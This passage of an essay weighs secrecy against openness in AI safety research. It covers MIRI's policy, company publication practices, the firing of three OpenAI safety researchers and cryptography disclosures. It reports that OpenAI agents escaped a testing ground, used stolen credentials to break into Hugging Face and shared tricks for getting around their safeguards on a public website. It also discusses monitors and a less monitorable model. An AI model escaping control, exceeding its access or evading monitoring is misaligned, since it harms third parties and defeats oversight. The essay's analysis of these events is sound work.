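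Near the end of the project, Kwa discussed it with an outside researcher, whose criticism would have led Kwa to leave sooner if it had come earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were so similar to what other computer scientists had already tried that few easy discoveries were left. One such conversation in the first few months might have saved a lot of work.

Kwa thought the team could have talked openly until it had impressive results, and only then gone private. One reader objected that the earlier material would already have revealed a lot by then. In principle it would, but Kwa replied that machine learning researchers follow up impressive results rather than everything they could deduce from what they read. Bostrom's remarks on attention support Kwa, although a promising team that suddenly went silent would also attract some attention.

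Besides secrecy, Kwa blames the team's inexperience, the difficulty of the subject and the long gaps between meetings with Soares. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, agreed that the project had solved no part of alignment. But he found the secrecy rules basically reasonable, and had learned more in those months than at any other time. Kwa and Gillen worked under the same rules on the same project and disagreed about them, so neither account is strong evidence about secrecy in general.

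### Judging work that nobody can read

Donors are in a worse position than the outside researcher who eventually talked to Kwa. Most could not judge this kind of mathematics even if they saw it, so they rely on experts, who can't see it either. A person deciding in 2019 whether to donate to MIRI could look at its older papers or ask an insider with access to the new work. Neither would have told them much about whether the secret research was succeeding, unless the insider was unusually candid.

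A large foundation could ask for a confidential review by an expert it chooses. Small donors can't, so they have to rely on reputation. Secrecy therefore suits groups that are already well known in the community. An unknown group that said its best work was secret would probably have trouble raising any money. Soares gave MIRI's improved finances as one reason it could adopt the policy in 2018 but not years earlier.

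Recruits had a similar problem, because MIRI was asking software engineers to choose it over other employers without being able to show them the technical details of the work. People who already trusted Yudkowsky and Soares would find that choice easier than experienced engineers who had never heard of them.

### The comparison with biosecurity

Effective altruists also work on biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks, and they became cautious about publishing in that field too. They generally avoid brainstorming in public about new ways to start a pandemic. Bostrom noted in 2011 that anyone could already look up the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus, and machines for making DNA were steadily improving. An expert's list of the most promising weapons could therefore be dangerous even if every fact in it was public.

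Secrecy is easier to agree on in biosecurity than in alignment. Most people can see why someone should not publish instructions for making a deadlier virus, and a researcher who leaves them out can still write about vaccines, air filters or early detection. In alignment, the useful part and the dangerous part may be the same. Anyone who publishes a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also tells companies how to make a better product.

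Biologists could also consult outside institutions. In December 2011 an advisory board to the US government recommended that two research teams leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The following March, after the teams had revised their papers, the board recommended publishing them in full. People still argue about that decision, but the board gave the teams a judgement from outside their laboratories. MIRI had no comparable body to consult in 2018, and Conjecture proposed to consult a list of prominent alignment researchers.

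In biosecurity, people with the same donors and forums accepted restrictions on what they wrote when the danger was clear. This suggests that these communities did not value openness too much to withhold anything. But they could accept such restrictions without learning much about security. A biosecurity researcher who never publishes a list of frightening viruses might still keep it in an online document that half a dozen former colleagues can open.

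### Shared values in place of vetting

The groups in this section mostly relied on shared values and reputation where a government would use vetting. Yudkowsky's document requires both a sincere commitment to the common good and screening like that for a security clearance. MIRI and Conjecture did not mention background checks when they explained their policies. Soares was willing to share unfinished research with a project that was committed to the common good, had an adequate security mindset and took a strong interest in deconfusion. At Conjecture, existing members of a secret project could object to a newcomer. Conjecture expected trust between organisations to rest mostly on the threat that anyone who leaked a secret would permanently ruin their reputation. It thought this was enough for the time being because the field was small.

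This works better than it might sound. Alignment researchers have often known each other for years and read thousands of words of each other's opinions, so they have much more to go on than a government adjudicator gets from a questionnaire. Someone who believes a leak could help cause a catastrophe also has a strong reason to be careful. The method is cheap and creates no vetting files to steal.

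Trust based on shared beliefs, friendship and reputation is a much weaker protection against somebody who is pretending. The community's beliefs are all on public forums, where a patient spy could learn to repeat them. Friends may not know about the debts or foreign ties that a background check would look for. The threat of a ruined reputation means little to a person who doesn't expect to be caught, or who plans to leave the field for a well-paid job at an AI company. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, researchers who quit to start a competing project take what they have learned with them, however good the security was.

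Sincere people also leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who spied at Los Alamos, acted out of conviction. An alignment researcher chosen for their strong principles might likewise feel obliged to tell someone if they came to believe that their own employer was the greatest danger.

This kind of trust is also hard for outsiders to earn. Judged by the community's usual methods, a talented graduate who had argued on LessWrong since school would seem safer than a security officer who had kept government secrets for twenty years.

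Trustworthy people are not necessarily good at keeping secrets, which takes practice. The LessWrong user Raemon raised this under Yudkowsky's post, asking how a project would teach confidentiality or test for it. Another user, lc, replied that clearances mostly screen out likely spies and would not help much. But governments have long taught the skill passably well, and an organisation can test it. It could offer an employee a bonus for getting a secret out of another team, then see whether anyone reports the suspicious questions. Raemon doubted that this would be especially hard, but thought that a group would have to actually try.

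## Company secrecy and outside checks on safety claims

MIRI had no products to sell, so few people had reason to suspect a commercial motive when it stopped publishing most of its research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have customers and rivals, so when one of them withholds a safety result, it may be protecting the public or its own sales. Outsiders often have only the company's word about which it is.

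### Three motives for secrecy

A company might keep information secret to stay ahead of its rivals, to prevent theft or misuse, or to avoid embarrassment. Knowing who the company is keeping the information from, and who a leak would harm, helps distinguish these motives.

| Motive | Who must not find out | Whom a leak would harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying ahead of rivals | Competing developers | The company | A cheaper way to train a model |
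| Preventing theft or misuse | Thieves, and anyone who would use the information to do harm | The public, and often the company too | The weights of a model that is good at hacking |
| Avoiding embarrassment | Customers, journalists and regulators | The company's reputation | A safety problem it has not solved |

The test is easiest to apply when an outside evaluator asks for access. Suppose the evaluator sells no competing product, signs a nondisclosure agreement and keeps its computers secure. The company then takes only a small risk by showing it a trade secret or a dangerous capability. An embarrassing failure is still risky to show, because an evaluator's job is to find and report failures. A company that turns such an evaluator away, or insists on removing criticism from its report, is probably worried about embarrassment. OpenAI has published some of the confidentiality and publication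 terms it agrees with outside testers, which helps readers look for such conditions.

Companies could withhold safety research to gain a competitive edge, avoid embarrassment or prevent misuse. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in the research training programme MATS, lists several ways a company might benefit from secrecy. It might gain an edge by advertising itself as the only safe company, or by waiting until the law requires a safety method that its rivals lack. It might also keep quiet about a method that works but costs too much to use, to avoid the embarrassment of being asked why it isn't using it. Withholding the details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards prevents misuse.

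Some reasons for not publishing don't fit the test. Writing a paper takes time, and a lot of useful engineering isn't novel enough for one. Some researchers also worry that a model trained on papers about misbehaving AI will be more likely to misbehave, which Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". A company with this worry would be withholding a paper to keep it from its own future models, and wouldn't mind people reading it. According to the post, benign reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work, so a missing paper is weak evidence of a bad motive.

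The test can't settle the case of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), Astra reportedly uses a design that improves its performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. The news site The Information described the design on 1 September 2026, two days before the model's release. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, so it evidently wanted to keep the details inside the company.

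All three motives fit. Rivals who learned the design could use it to catch up with OpenAI, and their systems would then also be hard to monitor, which could harm the public. The article was also embarrassing, because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company's servers. OpenAI disclosed at the launch that Astra was "less monitorable", as Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, noted in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive. That counts somewhat against embarrassment as the motive, but the article had already appeared before the launch.

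### From publishing to withholding

In 2017, companies were still publishing ideas as valuable as the transformer. The following year, OpenAI adopted a Charter that declared "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise the benefit to everyone (Euronews, 2026). A company that kept this promise could still have secrets, but it would need a better reason than its own sales. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse, which was at least consistent with this promise.

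By 2024 there were complaints that OpenAI was also trying to avoid embarrassment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Lobbyists have no special knowledge of whether a paper would help a thief, but they do know how legislators will react to it, so if Kokotajlo was right, OpenAI was probably managing its reputation. The company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

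Google DeepMind also tightened its rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. *On closed-door AI safety research* summarises the article, in which former researchers said DeepMind had become cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. The embargo addresses the first concern well, since six months may be long enough to put an idea into a product before anyone else reads about it. It does less to address the second, although a weakness in Gemini is less embarrassing once a newer version has replaced it.

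Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished and that the company should release more. Around the same time, Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk was published. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. But Gao admitted that other people doing the same work might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance on a few projects that drew attention to existential risk.

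A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Security researchers also wait for a fix before they publish a software flaw, but only until a set deadline. The most important alignment problems may have no solution for years, so a company that strictly required a solution before publication would withhold many of the papers that outsiders most need.

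Two researchers at Anthropic gave the post's author a more reassuring account. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said that researchers were generally very free to publish and that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. All this evidence comes from a handful of conversations and online comments, some by people who still worked for the companies they were describing. It shows that companies withhold some safety research, but it doesn't show how much they withhold.

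A former member of OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". This probably happens most easily between companies in the same city, whose staff know one another. So if a company withholds a safety method to stay ahead of rivals, those rivals may still hear about it fairly soon, while a professor in another country has to wait for the paper.

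OpenAI revised its principles in April 2026. According to Euronews, the new version still commits the company to building safe systems but makes AGI less central. A few months later, OpenAI had to explain a serious failure.

### The Hugging Face investigation

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a swarm of the agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and also gave information to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

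OpenAI probably wouldn't have invited the auditors if it cared only about avoiding embarrassment. But Blumenthal wrote, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only a single week. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. An auditor with one week of data can't tell how long something has been going on. The researchers apparently didn't need OpenAI's help to find the posts, because the posts were public.

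Those researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the website by June. Anybody could already read the website, so OpenAI's silence protected no trade secret, though it did protect the company's reputation. It may also have prevented some misuse, because the agents had posted tricks for getting around their safeguards. Blumenthal, relying on press reports, asked OpenAI to explain the limits on the audit. OpenAI may have had a good reason for them, such as private data in the logs.

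METR and Redwood also spent three weeks that summer testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally. They found several vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting production, but METR had not evaluated this, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the fixes.

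### How secrecy could harm alignment

Critics of company secrecy object both to this reliance on a company's word and to the work that secrecy wastes. If companies keep their safety research to themselves, each needs its own team for every problem. Independent researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, and may repeat work that a company has already finished. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that they may also neglect an obvious problem because they wrongly assume a company is working on it.

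An invented example shows how much sharing results could matter. Suppose five companies each have an independent 30% chance of finding a certain safety method this year. If they share their results, the chance that all five will have the method is the chance that at least one finds it, which is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If they don't share, each company has to find it separately, and the chance that all five do is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. The gap is so large because the example requires every company to have the method, which is the right standard if a model from any one of them could cause a catastrophe. If only the leading company needed it, sharing would raise its chance from 30% to 83%.

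Sharing might tempt some companies to close their safety teams and wait for others' results. If three of the five did so, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.7^2, or 51%, which is still far better than 0.2%. The post lists the need for separate teams as a possible benefit of secrecy, because a company that has done the research itself may apply it more skilfully. Sharing has a bigger drawback if the method also makes models more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, because all five companies could then build more capable models.

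Makers of self-driving cars already treat safety knowledge as proprietary. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues investigated why these companies were reluctant to share crash data. The people they interviewed regarded it as a competitive advantage, and one called data "the new gold". The comparison with AI is imperfect, because these companies must show that their cars are safe before putting them on the road. Developers of language models face no such requirement, so safety data is probably worth less to them and they have less reason to withhold it.

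Secrecy also makes dissent harder. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous can publish the argument for outsiders to judge only if the facts are public. Otherwise, the researcher can only try to persuade colleagues and, if that fails, must either drop the matter or break an agreement. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a 2024 complaint from current and former staff that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Departing OpenAI employees also used to risk losing equity they had already earned if they didn't sign a further agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI has since released most signatories from that agreement.

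Secrecy between teams can cause similar problems. One former OpenAI employee found that information about safety procedures was so divided up that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. An employee in that position may not know there is anything to object to.

### The argument over developing AGI in secret

These harms would be greatest if a company developed AGI without telling anyone. A few dozen people might decide whether the system was safe to use, and they would probably stand to gain a lot from using it. Nobody outside the company would know there was a decision to criticise. In an October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni doubt that anyone can reach superintelligence safely unless the people closest to the risks can work closely with outsiders. A secret success would also give one company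 a great deal of power, and its safety standards might be lower than its rivals'.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that openness might be worse. Every intelligence service would learn from an announcement where to find an AGI whose safeguards a thief could remove, as Yudkowsky feared in 2017. Rivals would also hurry, and a company that had planned a year of safety tests might cut them to a month. OpenAI has some reason to worry about spying. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals of October 2026 came weeks after the arrest of a Saudi engineer at the company, who was accused of bugging a room where executives met.

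A company could keep its weights and methods secret and still publish how its system behaved in tests and what went wrong, since a thief gains little from an incident report. The hardest decision is whether to reveal that the system exists, because rivals would work faster if they knew that someone had succeeded. How much faster depends on how close they already are. If several companies are within months of AGI, they would learn little from an announcement. If one company is years ahead, secrecy would be most useful, because it could give the company more time to work on safety, but also most dangerous, because the company would have the most power and hear the least criticism.

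A company can also keep a secret from the public much more easily than from spies. If an intelligence service had a microphone in the right room, it would know about the project while independent alignment researchers did not. The company would then lose its lead anyway, and would have gone without the researchers' criticism. Anyone who defends secret development as protection against theft therefore has to show that the company could keep the secret from a determined government.

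### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had co-written a 2025 paper arguing that developers can detect risks by reading a model's chain of thought, but that this ability is fragile. They had warned about developments like Astra's design.

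The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed account of OpenAI's investigation, which is described here from other outlets' summaries. OpenAI began looking for a leaker after The Information's article about Astra. In September, its security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI suspected them of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

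OpenAI's statements contain less detail. On the day of the dismissals, it told CBS News that the three researchers had acted "outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it called their conduct a "significant breach of trust". A spokesperson said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters, a research leader praised the researchers' contributions to safety and denied that the company had dismissed them for speaking out.

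The researchers replied in their letter, which they addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and in separate posts online. Each described a different situation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. A guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak and colleagues added that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he had made every effort to follow them as they stood. They considered close communication essential to building trust with METR.

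Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree to limit designs that nobody can monitor, which required talking to many people outside OpenAI. The researchers say he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and believed they supported it. He also checked in with his managers and took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

In Wang's account, OpenAI had let her read an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked again for IT to remove her access.

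All three deny being The Information's source and say they don't know who was. They had a reason not to leak the story, because they thought it undermined their work on getting companies to agree on limits.

### Weighing the two accounts

Both accounts could be largely true. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have told METR something OpenAI's rules did not allow. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint and pursued it more eagerly because the three were inconvenient.

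A security officer would object to disappearing messages about confidential work even if every message was harmless, because nobody can check afterwards what they said. The objection is weaker if OpenAI had not made its rules clear. The researchers say policies for the Hugging Face investigation kept changing during it, so staff may not have known which ways of talking to outsiders the company would later call unapproved.

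Balesni's removal of sensitive details is harder to judge. Someone has to decide what is sensitive, and a researcher who wants outsiders to understand a danger will probably leave in more than a security officer would. It also matters a good deal whether his managers approved the edited documents or only the project in general, and the researchers don't say which.

By Wang's account, OpenAI failed to apply need-to-know, because she had asked for her access to end. Most security officers would want an employee to report the mistake within minutes, as she says she did. OpenAI may have evidence that she did something worse, but it has not published any.

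Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. The timing fits, because all three had posted in September about safety concerns or the need to slow frontier AI development. But by the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing down, so that opinion alone doesn't explain the dismissals. The three researchers' contact with outsiders is a more likely explanation and is compatible with either side's account.

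OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In both disputes, the company treated as a leak what staff considered ordinary collaboration, which supports the premise that the norms of security and alignment research can be incompatible. However, that premise concerns security experts, and the people who lost their jobs in these disputes were alignment researchers.

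### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has not publicly said which policies the three broke or what information they mishandled. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the company misused the information, or whether OpenAI ever found The Information's source. The researchers heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but they say OpenAI never raised this with them. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review of either side's account.

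Without these facts, it is hard to tell which motive for secrecy led to the dismissals. OpenAI had a trade secret to protect if the information was Astra's design, but a leak would mainly have hurt its reputation if the information was evidence of how the company's agents had misbehaved. METR is not a competitor, so a conversation with METR alone would have been unlikely to help OpenAI's rivals.

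OpenAI can't publish the information it says was leaked without exposing it further. But it could let an independent person read the evidence in confidence and report whether the three broke a written rule. The US government similarly lets people appeal when it finds them ineligible for access to classified information.

The researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. According to the internal memo, the company agrees with their recommendations, which include embedding outside auditors and preserving the ability to monitor its models. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and in late October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Those assessors will need OpenAI's staff to explain what they are looking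 at. The researchers also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Until it does, a cautious employee will probably tell an assessor as little as possible.

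## Ways to share some results and withhold others

A research group can release part of a result, release it late, or show it only to certain people. If these arrangements satisfy both an alignment researcher who wants to publish and a security officer who wants to protect information, then the norms of open publication and need-to-know secrecy, however different they look, are compatible in practice.

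| Arrangement | Who learns what | When |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Everyone learns everything | After a set period |
| Findings without methods | Everyone learns what the researchers found, but not how | At once |
| Structured access | Outsiders use or test a system without getting a copy | As long as the owner allows |
| Confidential outside review | Reviewers see the secret material, and the public sees their verdict | Reviewers first, the public later |
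| Sharing among companies | Member companies learn, and the public usually doesn't | When the members agree |

### Delays, controlled access and private sharing

Google DeepMind delays publication of strategic papers by six months, which protects a commercial lead. A delay fails if the secret leaks early, as PHP's did, or if nobody uses the time to prepare. A dangerous training method is no safer to publish six months later if nothing else has changed.

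Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude have structured access. They send text to a model on the company's computers and get text back, but they don't receive the weights. The company can block users who misbehave. Structured access protects capabilities less well than it protects weights, because it doesn't prevent distillation. It also limits research. Researchers usually need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and they may be unable to repeat last year's experiment if the company has replaced the model.

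OpenAI used confidential outside review when it let METR and Redwood Research test how it monitors its own agents. Confidential review protects trade secrets and details of weak points while giving the public an outside judgement. The reliability of that judgement depends on the reviewers' access, which OpenAI reportedly limited in the Hugging Face investigation.

Companies can share results with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. A company that learns of an attack this way can protect its own model before criminals read about it. But no member can be sure that the others are telling it everything, and most companies dislike admitting weaknesses to their rivals. University researchers and developers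 outside the Forum may never hear of a problem that affects them too.

### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026 Google released a finding without its method. Its researchers had designed a circuit (a list of operations for a quantum computer) that a large enough machine could use to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and much of the web. The circuit was smaller than earlier designs. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the circuit's size but not its design. Google had consulted the US government, and wanted others to be able to verify the result without getting "a roadmap for bad actors", as the company's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* puts it.

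Google used a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that you have something without revealing it. The researchers wrote a program that checks the secret circuit's answers on 9,000 random inputs. The proof lets anyone confirm that a circuit of the stated size passed the check. Passing is strong evidence of accuracy, because a circuit that was wrong on 0.1% of inputs would have only about a 0.01% chance (0.999^9000) of getting all 9,000 right. The researchers acknowledge that the proof still revealed two general features of the design.

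The checking program had bugs. In April, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited them to forge a proof of a better result than Google's, as described in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). The forged proof was for a circuit with no Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive operations that any real circuit would need. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claim held up. But readers who could inspect the circuit would not have had to trust the program.

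The design stayed secret for about two months. André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, then published a circuit that needed slightly more logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) than Google's, 1,192 compared with 1,175, but about 11% fewer Toffoli gates. Ivezic (2026) writes in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that the main technique was already in a paper Google's team had published the previous October. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secret lasted only a few days, but Gidney, the Google researcher who designed the circuits, puts it at two months.

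Gidney had not expected the secret to last, and some of the reasons apply well beyond cryptography. Announcing a hidden solution draws attention to the problem. Other researchers also learn that a solution exists, which can be the hardest thing to find out, and a thief learns whom to pressure for the details. Gidney concluded, as Ivezic quotes, "We should just publish openly."

Openness was easy to justify here because no attacker could have used the circuit. According to Bischoff, the record for a quantum computer in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits. Two months of secrecy therefore prevented no attacks and left defenders without a design to check during that time. If the method had worked on ordinary computers, the delay might have been very valuable.

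### Anthropic's lattice papers

In November 2026 Anthropic combined a short delay with confidential review. An internal version of its model Claude had found several results about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices because cryptographers expect lattice problems to resist quantum computers. Their lattices are "structured", meaning they have extra regularity that makes the cryptography more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit.

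Anthropic showed the results to the US government and, on 16 November, to several members of a new panel of cryptographers. On 30 November it published four papers with machine-checked proofs. One describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three support the security of lattice systems, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

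The panel concluded the same day, in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. The attack's running time is roughly n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, the time grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had believed.

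However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become more secure by increasing k. With n = 256, the expression n^(log₂ n) equals 256^8, or 2^64, which would be alarming on its own, but the expression leaves out constants and the effect of k. With these included, the panel estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever make it practical.

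The panel advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography (methods meant to resist quantum computers) and to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. This request fits the practice of publishing failed attempts on alignment forums. If Claude spends a month failing to break a cipher, other people can use that as evidence of the cipher's strength only if they know about it.

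NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, replied on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Outsiders were already doing their own analysis. One day after the papers appeared, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, discussed which standards the attack might involve and what their users should do. Ryan had led the team that forged Google's proof, but this time could examine the mathematics itself.

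The two weeks before publication went less well. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers that they had seen the findings. False rumours spread that someone had broken RSA, an older and widely used encryption method.

Charles Hoskinson, who knew about the main paper in advance, then posted a hash of its title so he could later prove that he had known. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The calculation is hard to reverse, but anyone who guesses the text can check the guess. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that someone used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched.

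Aaronson, who works on the theory of quantum computing, could not see why Anthropic didn't release the paper as soon as the rumours began, since it posed no imminent threat. That seems right. The delay was useful at first because it gave the panel time to prepare a calm assessment, without which a paper on attacking encryption standards might have caused more alarm. But the delay stopped being useful once the panic it was meant to prevent had started.

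### The unpublished discoveries

Two days after Anthropic's papers came out, US officials revealed that there were other results they would not describe. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other bodies. The three bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

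Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that a discovery threatening encryption was separate from the lattice papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the affected algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of it through classified channels.

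On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They also brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography to the first half of 2027, from several years away.

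Readers can check the lattice results by reading the proofs, but for the other discoveries they have to decide whether to trust the companies and the intelligence agencies. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Soghoian understands that the experts who know more have promised to keep quiet, and would risk losing access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. NIST's statement names no affected algorithms, and its expression of confidence seems to cover only the lattice results.

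Organisations can at least act on this warning without knowing what the weakness is, because the remedy is to replace the old encryption in any case. But they do need to know how urgent the problem is. The cryptographer Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), notes that the NSA, unlike most of us, has secrets to keep for 75 years or more. Soghoian worries that organisations will panic and replace their encryption too quickly, which could take important systems down. A business that doesn't know how serious the weakness is can't weigh that risk against the risk of waiting.

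The NSA's guidance also seems to have revealed part of the secret. It told operators to look for several methods, including elliptic curves other than two of the larger ones. That category includes P-256, a smaller curve used across much of the internet. The guidance did not list RSA. The same day, Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. This is a good guess, but Matishak and Martin observe that the guidance doesn't say anyone has weakened these methods, and that none of them were approved for the government's most sensitive systems anyway.

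Other hints pointed in different directions. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company knew something it couldn't yet explain and told people to assume that RSA was also at risk. Prince then retreated to recommending the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, found "not very clear". Officials can't entirely avoid this problem, because advice specific enough to follow also shows attackers where to look, while vague advice leaves defenders guessing.

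Withholding the methods seems reasonable for now. People use the affected cryptography today, and replacing it will take years, so an attacker who learned a practical method would have plenty of time to use it. The methods may not stay secret that long, though. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third could probably find them too.

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research by citing Goldwasser (2026), who argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. That argument supports looking for weaknesses more than it supports hiding them, because outside cryptographers can't learn from an attack they can't read. If a named panel published its verdict without the technical details, the public would have something to rely on besides the companies and the intelligence agencies.

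### Three kinds of alignment result

Alignment researchers could use the same arrangements for a finding about how a model behaves. Suppose they discover that a certain kind of training makes a company's model less honest. They can publish the finding, the test and most of the data immediately. If a few of the prompts would help people misuse the model, they can withhold those until the company has fixed the problem, but share them in confidence with other researchers in the meantime. Outsiders with structured access to the model can run the published part of the test themselves.

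In this case the conflict mostly disappears, because the researcher can publish nearly everything readers need and withhold what an attacker would want. The conflict remains if people have already downloaded the weights, because the prompts may then never be safe to release.

An outside evaluator's report is harder to divide, because the evidence for a criticism may include the company's secrets. The evaluator can write a public report with a confidential annex. The contract should list what the company may remove from the public version, such as unreleased designs and unfixed weak points, and leave the conclusions to the evaluator. Another reviewer, whom the company doesn't choose, could compare the public and full versions and state publicly whether the cuts change the meaning. The lattice panel didn't need this check, because Anthropic published the papers along with the verdict, so anyone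 could look for mistakes.

The company's staff also need written rules on what they may tell an evaluator, which was one of the points in dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Even with good rules, a conflict remains when a report's conclusion reveals a secret. If a new design makes a model hard to monitor, an honest report has to include that fact, and a rival may guess the cause from it. The company has a fair claim to withhold the design, but a much weaker claim to withhold the warning.

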